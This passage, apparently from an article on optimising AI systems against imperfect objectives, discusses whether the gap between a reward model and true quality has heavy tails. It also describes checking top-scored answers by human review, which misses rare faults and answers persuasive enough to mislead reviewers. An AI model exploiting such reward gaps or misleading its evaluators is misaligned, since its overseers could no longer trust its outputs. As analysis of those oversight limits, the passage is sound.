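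The argument that does concern tails is that the gap can grow along any of the many dimensions that the objective leaves unconstrained. This produces a heavy tail if a single contribution to the error can be enormous, as Bailey found with unnoticed faults in scientific instruments. If the error is instead the sum of many small, independent contributions, it will be close to normal. Maier and colleagues don't measure which case applies to AI systems, because they think nobody could.

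People can often recognise a bad answer even when they can't define a good one, and they need to judge only the answers that selection would favour. An engineer could have a reward model score a million answers to a prompt, then ask people to assess the top hundred. This would show how good the top 1 in 10,000 really are. It would not reveal faults rarer than one in a million, and it would fail if the answers were too complicated for people to assess or persuasive enough to mislead them.
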